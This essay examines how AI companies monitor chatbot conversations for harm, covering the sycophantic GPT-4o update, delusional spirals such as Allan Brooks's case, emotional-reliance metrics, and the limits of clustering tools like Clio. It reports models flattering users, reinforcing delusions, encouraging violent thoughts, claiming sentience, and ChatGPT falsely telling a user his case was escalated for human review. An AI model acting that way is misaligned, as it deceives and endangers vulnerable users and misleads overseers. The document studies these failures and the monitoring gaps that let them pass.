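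In the trial, a conversation counted as positive if any of its messages did, which makes long conversations look more emotional than they are. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages would flag about 10% of harmless conversations with ten messages, and $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of those with a hundred. Phang and colleagues adjust for this bias in an appendix. For the platform data, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

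The classifiers were much less suited to discovering delusions, because none of the five broad themes concerns false beliefs. Someone happily convinced he has made a scientific breakthrough may not sound lonely or needy, and then all five would return "no" and the narrower classifiers would never run. The platform analysis also covered only voice conversations, so it would have missed delusions that developed in text.

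Even the finding about heavy users had little immediate effect. The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT nudge users to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and that the company set the idea aside until months later, after reports of serious harm.

### The flattering update of April 2025

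In March 2025, the month the study appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. That month, a woman also complained to the US Federal Trade Commission after her son had a "delusional breakdown", according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. Some of the earliest dated warnings about delusions therefore came from users and a relative.

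In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users too readily, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI was unusually frank about the results of its checks.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
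| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI released the update anyway because the user trial had gone well. It completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday early usage and user feedback clearly showed that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from a Bloomberg report that circulated at the time, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

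The favorable user trial is less surprising given how OpenAI trained the update. The company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it acknowledges can favor agreeable replies. The trial relied partly on the same kind of approval, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people could do well in both training and the trial. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a blog post, quotes New York Times reporting that people in the trial were also more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, which a company could easily mistake for a sign of quality.

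*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online posts about ChatGPT, classified about 10% of the discussions as positive toward its sycophancy. Some users in these discussions valued the emotional support.

Flattery was a known risk. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also working on emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. A grader given a definition of sycophancy and run on replies from the old and new versions would have had a good chance of detecting the change. Clustering by topic probably would not have detected it, since people were asking for the same things as before.

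The expert testers noticed the problem first, though they described a feeling rather than a specific fault. OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention to them. It has promised to let such judgments block a release even when the measurements look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

Restoring the previous version did not end the delusions. One of the best-documented delusional spirals took place in May, after the rollback, and the strange emails had arrived before the update.

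### What Anthropic's filter left out

Anthropic's own study of emotional use, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (June 2025), began with about 4.5 million conversations. A filter removed creative writing and kept conversations in which people sought advice, coaching, counseling, companionship or romantic role-play for emotional or psychological reasons. It also removed role-play with fewer than four messages from the user. Anthropic then used Clio to analyze the remaining 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total.

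Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone asked for dangerous weight-loss advice.

Clustering added details that a count of categories would have missed. For example, a single "counseling" category would have combined people working through their own anxiety with mental health professionals drafting clinical documents. Anthropic also noticed that long coaching or counseling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, although the user had come for something else.

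The study could not have discovered much about delusions, as Anthropic acknowledges. It left delusions and extreme patterns of use for separate research, and did not follow individual users over time. Even if it had included delusions, its filter for emotional needs would have been an obstacle. If a man who believes he has broken the internet's encryption asks Claude to check his equations, the conversation looks like a request for help with mathematics, and the filter might remove it before clustering begins.

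Anthropic also compared the mood of users' first three messages with that of their last three. Mood improved slightly on average, and the company called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring". That is fair for increasing distress, but a user whom the model is convincing that he is a genius may also become happier with each message, so his conversation would count as a good one. Some of the improvement may also occur because people tend to describe their problem first.

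OpenAI's study showed that a few people accounted for much of the emotional use, but it detected that use only through cues listed in advance. Anthropic's study could find unexpected subjects within emotional conversations, but could not tell whether a hundred such conversations came from a hundred people or from one.

### A million words from one user

Allan Brooks talked with ChatGPT for nearly a month in the spring of 2025. It convinced him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and to contact the US National Security Agency. After he recovered from the delusion, he shared more than a million words of transcripts with Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher.

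OpenAI had put the prompts for its emotional classifiers online, so outsiders could use them. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that the company had a way to notice that something was wrong, though it does not mean that OpenAI ran those tools on the conversation while it was happening.

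One extreme case can't show how many harmless conversations the same tools would flag. A classifier for emotional language might also flag a warm reply to a nervous student. But repeated flags are much more informative than single ones. If a classifier flagged 10% of ordinary replies and 60% of replies in a spiral, then over 200 replies an ordinary user would get about 20 flags and a user in a spiral about 120. If each reply were independent, an ordinary user would almost never reach 50. Real replies are not independent, and someone who enjoys romantic role-play might be flagged often without being in a spiral. Even so, a reviewer who sorted accounts by their share of flagged replies would have a fairly short list to start with.

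Brooks also reported the problem himself. He first asked ChatGPT to tell OpenAI, and it replied that it had escalated the conversation and that the case was "marked for human review". Neither claim was true, because ChatGPT cannot request a review. This separate fault in the model may have delayed a real report. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, whose first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He wrote again, more urgently, and received general advice about chatbot errors.

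In Brooks's case, OpenAI mostly failed to use what it had. It had tools that could flag the messages and a direct report from Brooks, but Adler found no sign that the report reached anyone who could change the product. OpenAI also mostly failed to use what it knew about emotional reliance more generally, since it had evidence about heavy users in March. Flattery was a known risk that nobody had arranged to measure. With delusions, OpenAI came closest to failing to discover the problem, because the classifiers in the March study had no broad theme for them and users were the first to describe the pattern.

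Journalists then made the pattern public. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tests chatbots for these behaviors, describes a trickle of reports that "became a flood" in the summer of 2025. Friends noticed too. In one post from *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), a user described a friend who had begun sending long AI-written texts about alternate realities. The study searched online discussions for 73 keywords related to sycophancy and found that about 2.6% of the discussion concerned delusions.

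Clinicians also saw cases, but a doctor with only one or two such patients would have had trouble recognizing a trend. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later review of psychiatrists' notes found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part.

### Counting the cases

Once OpenAI had defined three problems, it could estimate how many users and messages showed signs of them. It published the estimates in late October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*.

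| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The newsletter Platformer calculated that the percentages came to about 560,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

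Estimates this small depend heavily on the classifier's errors. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to find more true cases. If its classifier wrongly flagged one in 20,000 harmless messages, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.005%, half the reported figure for psychosis and mania. The company does not publish the error rate, and it warns that the estimates may change substantially.

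These figures describe the users' condition, not the model's behavior. A person can show signs of mania in a conversation that ChatGPT handles well. OpenAI separately estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% for severe mental health symptoms, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. It does not say how common such replies were before the update. The standards also leave room for disagreement, since clinicians who rated the same replies agreed on whether they were acceptable 71% to 77% of the time.

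More than 170 clinicians helped with this work, and OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. By 2026, emotional reliance was one of the twenty categories that Williams and colleagues tracked before and after each release. Their grader, which looks for replies that encourage "harmful dependency, exclusivity, or manipulation", flagged 12.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2. The researchers replayed old conversations with GPT-5.4 and forecast a rate of 10.6, but the actual rate was 32.1, about three times as high. They also underestimated the rate of replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. That rate was 3.5 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, and they forecast 3.1 for GPT-5.4 but later measured 5.2.

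Attachment that builds gradually may be particularly hard to forecast in this way. If GPT-5.4 fostered dependence a little at a time, replaying a single reply would miss most of the effect. Williams and colleagues mention this kind of limitation, but they saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments that simulated several turns, so the difficulty may have another cause.

The 32.1 counts replies in which the model encouraged dependence. OpenAI's October estimate is nearly the same, at 0.03% of messages, or 30 in 100,000, but it counts signs of heightened attachment in the conversation, however the model responded. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is more useful because the definition stayed the same, and it shows that the problem became about two and a half times as common from one model to the next. A year and a half earlier, OpenAI had no such measurement in its release process.

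### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic returned to the subject with a design that combined classifiers and clustering. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They were looking for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning a risk that the conversation leaves someone with false beliefs or leads them to judge or act against their own values. They divided it into three categories:

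- **Reality distortion:** the assistant confirms a false or doubtful belief, such as a government plot against the user.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, or whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over important personal decisions, for example by sending messages to a partner that the assistant wrote word for word.

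They also tracked four conditions that might make these risks worse: treating the assistant as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, such as during a crisis.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category, and described how Claude and the user had behaved in the conversations that raised concern. Clio then clustered these descriptions.

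Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The severe forms of the other two categories were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and was below 1% in software development.

Because a conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any, Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief or regretted an action. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then returned to write that "it wasn't me". The real rates are probably higher, since many people who regret something would not go back and tell the chatbot.

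More than 95% of the classifiers' ratings were within one level of a human's, but their accuracy is still hard to judge. Being within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would meet it whenever the human's rating wasn't "severe".

Clustering revealed one of the classifiers' mistakes. The authority category was meant to cover users who submit to the assistant, and some clusters contained people who called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, but in other clusters users made Claude call *them* "Master". This reversal was the second most common of the five kinds of relationship the researchers identified among the flagged conversations. The classifier alone would have counted these people as submissive users.

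The clusters also showed that the distortion usually happened when Claude emphatically agreed with something the user already believed, using words like "CONFIRMED". Claude rarely invented facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, rather than the prophets and conspiracies in the news.

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also higher when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values. A search that starts from unhappy users, like the one Sheahan ran on ChatGPT, would therefore miss many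 people the assistant had misled.

The rated conversations went back to late 2024, so the researchers could apply their new categories to older conversations. Moderate and severe cases had become more common during 2025, with a sharp rise around June, when Anthropic published its largely reassuring study. Newer models may have behaved differently, people may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Anthropic reported the trend only after it had written categories for it, months after the press had covered similar cases at other companies.

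### Categories drawn from the transcripts of people who were harmed

Moore and colleagues instead started with people who already knew that a chatbot had harmed them. Nineteen users or their families provided complete logs, 391,562 messages in all. Members of the team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples from the logs and a few logs in full, and wrote down the patterns they saw. They reduced an initial 53 categories to 28 and had a language model apply those to every message. The model agreed moderately with human labels (kappa 0.57), but the human labelers agreed with each other only slightly more (0.61).

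This produced categories that the earlier emotional classifiers had not emphasized. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21% of its messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in about a third of cases. More than 80% of the chatbot's messages showed signs of sycophancy, but this figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because ordinary users may also receive a lot of flattery. The researchers note that their categories are not specific to delusional conversations.

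These people came forward because they had been harmed, so their logs can't show how common delusional spirals are. The logs are much more useful for learning what to look for.

In August 2026, much of the same team turned the logs into a test for newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users and had each model write the next reply. In the original transcripts, 86% of the scored replies showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4.

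That comparison overstates the progress. The researchers had picked stretches where the chatbot behaved badly, so a new reply would probably look better even from the same model. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was 50%, so about half of the apparent improvement came without switching to a newer model. The fairer comparison is between that 50% and GPT-5.4's 16%, which is still much better.

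Most automated tests reach a model through an API, a connection for developers, instead of the chat window that the public uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences in behavior between the two, so a model that does well through the API could still do worse with ordinary users.

Models remain particularly weak in long conversations. When Moore and colleagues placed 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before the test, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already identified long conversations as an area where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. Brooks's spiral lasted for weeks, so a test of short exchanges would have given the model far less opportunity to fail as it did with him.

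## How far the analyst's choices decide what clustering finds

Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional use had little chance of finding delusions, partly because a filter selected the conversations before Clio clustered them. Clio had no list of categories, but staff had already decided what kind of conversation to look at. Every clustering run involves decisions like this. A skeptic can therefore argue that clustering only moves analysts' expectations to an earlier step.

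Researchers who build clustering systems describe the analyst's influence differently. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who clustered ChatGPT conversations from four countries, call their method "free to discover whatever structure exists in the data". Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the question Clio answers about each conversation affects which conversations end up close together. Cohen and colleagues consider the quality of any set of topics "inherently subjective". In their example, film reviews are labeled by whether the reviewer liked the film. A program that groups the reviews by genre may score badly against those labels, even though the analyst may have wanted genres.

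### Choosing the conversations and the question

Clustering can find a pattern only if the sample contains it. Tamkin and colleagues studied everyday Claude use in a million conversations from about a week in October 2024. A sample from August would presumably have contained fewer conversations about homework. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited people through Clickworker, a site that pays for small online tasks, and "online earning" was one of the largest topics in India and Pakistan. They acknowledge that their recruitment plausibly inflated the topic's share.

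The choice of facet matters even more, as an invented conversation shows. A woman plans to leave her job and spend her savings opening a board game shop. She asks an assistant to check the arithmetic in her business plan. The assistant corrects two sums, calls the plan one of the most impressive it has seen, and tells her she is ready to resign. It doesn't mention that the plan assumes every customer will come back every week.

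One of Clio's facets is the task the user wanted done. For this conversation, the answer would be something like "check the arithmetic in a business plan", and Clio would group the conversation with others under a title such as "Review small business plans". The embedding model receives only that answer, which doesn't mention the flattery, so no clustering algorithm could recover it.

Now suppose the facet is "How did the assistant treat the user?" The answer might be "It praised her plan lavishly, urged her to resign and ignored a weak assumption." Clustering would then place this conversation near one where the assistant called a teenager's poem a masterpiece, and another where it told a man he was right to cut off his brother. An analyst would see a group of flattering replies without having listed flattery as a category. But this facet leaves out most of the subject matter, so the analyst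 might not notice that some of these people were about to make risky decisions.

The second facet also depends on the summarizing model. If that model described the assistant as "warm and encouraging", clustering would group the conversation with thousands of others in which the assistant replied well.

The skeptic is right that expectations enter early, since somebody has to think of asking how the assistant treats people. But the analyst only has to guess roughly where a fault might be, not what it is. This is a much looser expectation than a category for flattery, because the same question could also turn up scolding, condescension or something nobody had considered.

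### What the summary leaves out

Summaries discard nearly all of the text. In the public chats that Zhang and colleagues studied, conversations averaged 1,143 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and summaries averaged 21.5, less than 2% of the length. Language models answered questions about the whole collection better from the summaries than from the full conversations, which suggests that the summaries preserve topics well. However, the researchers had also used summaries to work out the topics in their answer key, so the test was unlikely to penalize anything the summaries left out.

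Clio's summarizing model must also leave out proper nouns. This protects privacy, but 500 requests to praise one brand of hose, which would suggest a campaign, would look the same as 500 requests about 500 different brands. Tamkin and colleagues found that when the summary of a long conversation omitted some of its topics, the model typically kept the more harmful requests. That helps a safety team, but it makes the map somewhat less faithful to ordinary use.

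### Embeddings and the number of clusters

An embedding can put two texts close together for a reason the analyst doesn't care about. *TriTopic* (Egger, 2026) gives the example of two hotel reviews, one praising the breakfast buffet and the other praising dinner. Both are positive and about food, so they may end up in one cluster called "Food". A hotel couldn't use that cluster to find out which meal to improve.

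Chrabrowa, Hadeliya and colleagues (2023), in *Going beyond research datasets*, measured how much the embedding model matters at Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. They tried four embedding models and kept the rest of their method the same. On customers' messages about purchases, the average score for recovering the right groups rose from 65.9 to 83.2 out of 100. The best model was trained on 2.5 million messages that staff had already tagged with 512 labels, so the old categories shaped the embeddings used to look for new ones. For messages between buyers and merchants, where no such tags existed, a different model did best.

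These were small models by current standards. *RAILS* (Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski, 2026) describes a system at the software company Zendesk that uses embeddings only to suggest possible labels, while a language model makes the final choice. Switching the embedding model changed the average score by less than one point, while switching the language model from Amazon's Nova Lite to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it from 64.1 to 74.8. The system also uses a separate prompt for each test collection, with examples of how specific the labels should be, so the analyst's expectations still influence the results, but anyone can read them in the prompt.

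Cohen and colleagues also point out that an embedding model may represent a topic poorly if the topic emerged after the model was trained. This matters for finding unexpected uses, because clustering might group conversations about a new drug or a new kind of scam with older topics that they only vaguely resemble.

The analyst also chooses how finely to divide the conversations. Liu and colleagues set the number of clusters in Simple-Clio to give about 150 conversations per cluster on average. A pattern with ten conversations would then usually be a small part of a larger cluster. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) shows the effect in scientific papers. With 40 topics instead of 20, separate topics appeared for sleep problems, stroke and stem cells. Someone reading the 20 topics might not have known that the collection included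 papers on sleep.

Software can suggest how many clusters to use, but different methods give different answers. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time from 25 language models formed just two main clusters, with time as a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim on 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. One clustering method produced 42 or 44 clusters depending on a setting, another produced five, and a third suggested four. Labeling each response by what it compared time to gave a much clearer picture. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of responses and weaving in only 3.3%, with many other comparisons making up the rest. An analyst looking for unusual responses would want to see those other comparisons, which a two-cluster summary hides.

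### Who names the clusters and who reads them

Clio instructs its naming model to write a title that reflects most of the summaries it reads, "rather than reflecting only one or two". This is sensible for describing a group, but a model that follows this instruction will leave out the odd conversations that someone looking for surprises would want.

Reviewers judged 99% of titles accurate for clusters of ordinary conversations and 96% for clusters of conversations that safety tools had flagged. The most common fault in the flagged clusters' titles was describing the type of harm too generically. Titles also become broader higher up the hierarchy. In an example from public chats, a philosophical question about what is real and a question about reducing the load on a graphics processor both end up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which is accurate but too broad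 to give anyone a reason to look inside.

The prompts for these broader titles also include a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior. This moves known kinds of harm higher on the map, where staff are more likely to see them. It doesn't help staff find the shopkeeper's conversation, which sits under a title about business plans that would interest neither a fraud investigator nor anyone looking for flattery.

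Pictures of clusters can mislead readers too. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced their own collection of metaphors to a two-dimensional plot, as Jiang and colleagues had done, it captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Clio uses a different technique to reduce 768 dimensions to two for its map. It forms the clusters before drawing the map, so the map doesn't affect them, but an analyst shouldn't read too much into a gap between two groups.

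### Twenty-four categories beside 184 topics

The four-country study is a useful test because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used both methods on the same conversations. They sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 categories and also clustered them, which produced 36 to 53 topics per country, 184 in all. The table compares some of the largest topics with the nearest OpenAI category.

| Topic from clustering | Share of the country's conversations | Nearest OpenAI category |
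|---|---|---|
| Urdu–English translation | Pakistan 7.2% | Translation |
| Health and wellness | Brazil 9.2%, India 8.0% | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
| Self-reflection and emotions | Brazil 5.5% | Relationships and personal reflection |
| Current affairs | Nigeria 7.0% | No specific category |
| Online earning | Pakistan 5.9%, India 5.7% | No specific category |

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that several of these topics have no counterpart in OpenAI's list. This is fair for current affairs, online earning, and the religious questions that were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan. It is less convincing for the first three rows, because the categories already showed that Pakistan led in translation and Brazil in health. Clustering also showed which languages people were translating between, which is useful, but the categories had hardly prevented that discovery.

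The researchers' choices also affected the topics. They made 500 small clusters per country, then merged similar ones, aiming for about 50 topics and judging by eye when to stop, so the totals of 36 and 53 partly reflect that judgment. One language model drafted the titles, another checked them, and the researchers reviewed the results. Between 5% and 9% of each country's conversations had no topic, typically because they were very short, off-topic, or full of code or mixed languages. Someone searching for unexpected uses would want to read some of these conversations.

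Merging the topics into ten themes by keyword then hid some of what clustering had found. None of the themes is about self-reflection, although it was one of Brazil's five largest topics. The religion theme appears only in Nigeria and Pakistan, but the sample of conversations that one of the researchers read in full included a Brazilian user who pasted in a verse of scripture and described preparing for a religious role. Brazil's zero for religion means only that no Brazilian topic title contained a matching keyword.

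### Do the same clusters come back?

Most clustering programs start from random positions set by a number called the seed, so a different seed can produce different groups from the same data. Oliya and colleagues ran a conventional clustering system on customer-support messages for over a year. Each run produced a new set of groups, and their methods for matching old groups to new ones often failed. They list this lack of continuity among the system's main problems. Anthropic's tool also produces a new set of groups on each run.

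Published measurements give a mixed picture, and many concern older methods that group texts by the words they share. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) used one of these, Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), on discussions from Reddit. The researchers reran it with five more seeds and compared the lists of words that defined matching topics, using the Jaccard index:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

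The overlap between two lists is the number of words on both divided by the number on at least one. The average was about 0.34. If each list had ten words, matching topics would share about five, since 5/15 is 0.33. The overall quality scores hardly changed, so someone who checked only those would have thought the topics were stable. The researchers advise reading their topic names as the product of one particular seed.

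The number of topics can affect stability too. In *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025), the seed mattered most when LDA produced five topics and least when it produced 200. The COVID-19 study used a different method and found that topics stayed stable across random starts, even when there were more than 25.

Large topics also tend to appear whichever method is used. *LLLMs* (2025) grouped research papers about the limitations of language models twice, once with an embedding-based method and once with the concept-extraction system LLooM. The major topics largely matched, and both methods showed similar trends for work on multiple languages. Some topics matched less well, and the researchers had to pair one of them by hand.

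There is less evidence about whether cluster names persist. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) reports that cluster summaries stayed much the same whether the naming model read three, five or seven texts. But the model read the texts closest to the center of each cluster, which are likely to resemble each other, so the test gives little evidence of how it would have named the clusters from their unusual texts.

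### How much repeated runs and extra facets help

Analysts who use clustering don't have to rely on a single run. Egger's program runs the clustering many times and groups the texts that usually end up together. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) compared each topic with the results from five other seeds to find any that did not reappear. Both are good ways to avoid reporting a topic that exists only because of one random seed.

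They can work against discovery, though. Suppose a small pattern forms its own cluster in 20% of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

An analyst who reads the results of all ten runs will probably find the behavior, but one who keeps only the clusters that appear in most runs has less than a 1% chance of keeping it. Repeated runs therefore help most with discovery when someone reads every cluster, including those that appear only once. At 1,000 titles per run and five seconds per title, reading the titles from all ten runs would take about 14 hours.

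Repetition also can't correct an error that every run shares. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, generated 50 artificial collections of texts from ten known topics and ran LDA on each collection 50 times. The results generally resembled each other more than they resembled the true topics. The study tested LDA on simulated text, so the size of the effect may not carry over to systems like Clio. But the same problem would arise with the business plan if the summary omitted the flattery, because the flattery would then be missing from all ten runs.

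Oliya and colleagues deal with instability by carrying labels forward. Each week they give their language model the existing labels that best match a new message, and the model can reuse one or create another. This keeps the names of recurring topics stable. However, the system merges a new label into an old one if their embeddings are similar enough. It might merge "Write reviews of products the user sells" into "Write product reviews", which would remove the detail that makes the request suspicious.

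Extra facets are more useful than extra runs in the business plan example, because they can recover information that the first summary dropped. They also add little cost. If someone scored each conversation for flattery and colored Clio's map of tasks by that score, the map would show whether flattery was concentrated in business advice. But flattery spread evenly across every task would color the whole map faintly and could be easy to overlook.

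Clustering on five facets will still miss a fault that none of them covers. The broadest question, what the assistant did wrong, requires the least guesswork from the analyst, but the search then depends on whether the model answering it can recognize the fault.

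## Rare failures and what a clean search can prove

Even a judge that recognizes every fault can report only the faults in the conversations it reads, and a clustering system needs several similar conversations to form a group. Both limits matter most for rare failures, some of which are serious. One conversation in which a model helps somebody plan an attack could matter more than ten thousand containing minor fabrications.

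Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio doesn't help with finding rare patterns, even ones that could do great damage, such as one isolated case of extreme misuse. They list this as one of Clio's fundamental limitations, separate from the errors that better models might fix.

### Why clustering loses small groups

The k-means algorithm places cluster centers to reduce the total squared distance between conversations and their nearest centers. Suppose ten conversations show a strange new use, each at a squared distance of 0.8 from the nearest center. Giving them their own center would reduce the total by at most 8. If splitting an ordinary cluster of 300 résumé requests lowers their average squared distance by 0.05, the total falls by 15. With only one center to spare, splitting the résumé cluster reduces the total more, so the ten strange conversations stay in whatever cluster is nearest.

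Rare failures are hard to notice when they are grouped with more common conversations. Anthropic's cost estimate for Clio assumes about 100 conversations per cluster, and the model that names each cluster reads 50 summaries, so it has an even chance of seeing the summary of any particular conversation. It is also instructed to describe what most of the summaries share. An analyst could ask for much smaller clusters, but splitting a million conversations into groups of ten would produce 100,000 titles, which would take about 140 hours to read at five seconds each.

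Minimum cluster sizes remove small groups even when k-means separates them. If a cluster needs at least $c$ conversations and the sample contains $N$, a pattern must occur at a rate of about $c/N$ to get its own cluster. Google's study of image requests used a minimum of 50 conversations in a sample of 2.1 million, or 2.4 per 100,000. In a sample of 100,000, the same minimum would require a rate of 50 per 100,000. These are best-case figures because they assume that every example lands in the same cluster. Anthropic's safety runs drop the minimum sizes but still use k-means, which may not separate small groups.

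### Judging each conversation separately

A classifier can catch a single case if somebody foresaw that kind of harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic now has Claude check its own conversations this way. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and a priority score for human review, then explains its assessment in one sentence. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

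On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is the standard for these figures, so harmful conversations that both miss don't lower them. At that false positive rate, ten million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false flags, and a person would see a single dangerous conversation among them only if it got a high priority score.

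Self-assessment is broader than a classifier for one harm, and Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But it still depends on Claude recognizing a request as harmful, and it is designed to find misuse by people, not strange faults in Claude's replies to innocent questions.

### How OpenAI set a threshold for new faults

When a search finds nothing, the company needs to know how common a fault could be if the search still missed it. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that ChatGPT traffic would contain no new type of misaligned behavior at or above a certain rate. They then audited about 700,000 conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026.

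To calculate the rate, they assumed that the audit would find any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new types. They accepted a 5% chance that some type occurring at or above that rate would appear fewer than 10 times.

For one type with a true rate of $\theta$, the number of occurrences $K$ in a random sample of $N$ follows a binomial distribution. The chance of fewer than 10 occurrences is

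$$\Pr[K < 10] = \sum_{k=0}^{9} \binom{N}{k}\, \theta^k (1-\theta)^{N-k}.$$

With up to 10 new types, the chance that at least one falls short is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. (Statisticians call this the union bound.) Each type can therefore have at most a 5%/10 = 0.5% chance of falling short, and the threshold is the smallest $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\Pr[K < 10] \le 0.005.$$

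When $N$ is very large and $\theta$ very small, the answer depends almost entirely on the expected number of occurrences, $\lambda = N\theta$. The condition becomes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} e^{-\lambda}\, \frac{\lambda^k}{k!} \le 0.005.$$

If $\lambda$ is 10, the left side is about 0.46, because a fault with ten expected occurrences will often appear only seven or eight times. At 15 it is 0.07, and at 20 it is just under 0.005. So the sample has to contain about 20 expected occurrences to make 10 nearly certain, and

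$$\theta \approx \frac{20}{700{,}000} \approx 2.86 \times 10^{-5},$$

or 2.86 per 100,000, which is one in 35,000.

The audit found no new type of fault. If its assumptions hold, it had at most a 5% chance of missing a new fault that common. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that no such fault exists, because that probability also depends on how likely a new fault was before anyone looked.

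### What could remain below the threshold

A fault just below OpenAI's threshold could occur about 2,860 times in 100 million replies. A sample of 100,000 would contain about three examples on average, and the chance of it containing ten would be less than 1 in 1,000. A team that audited only 100,000 replies and also needed ten examples would have a threshold of 20 per 100,000, seven times as high as OpenAI's.

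A fault near the threshold could be found or missed, depending on how many times it happens to appear in the sample. The table shows the chance that a fault would appear fewer than 10 times in OpenAI's sample.

| True rate per 100,000 | Expected occurrences in 700,000 | Chance of fewer than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.86 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 1.43 | 10 | 46% |
| 0.29 | 2 | Over 99.9% |

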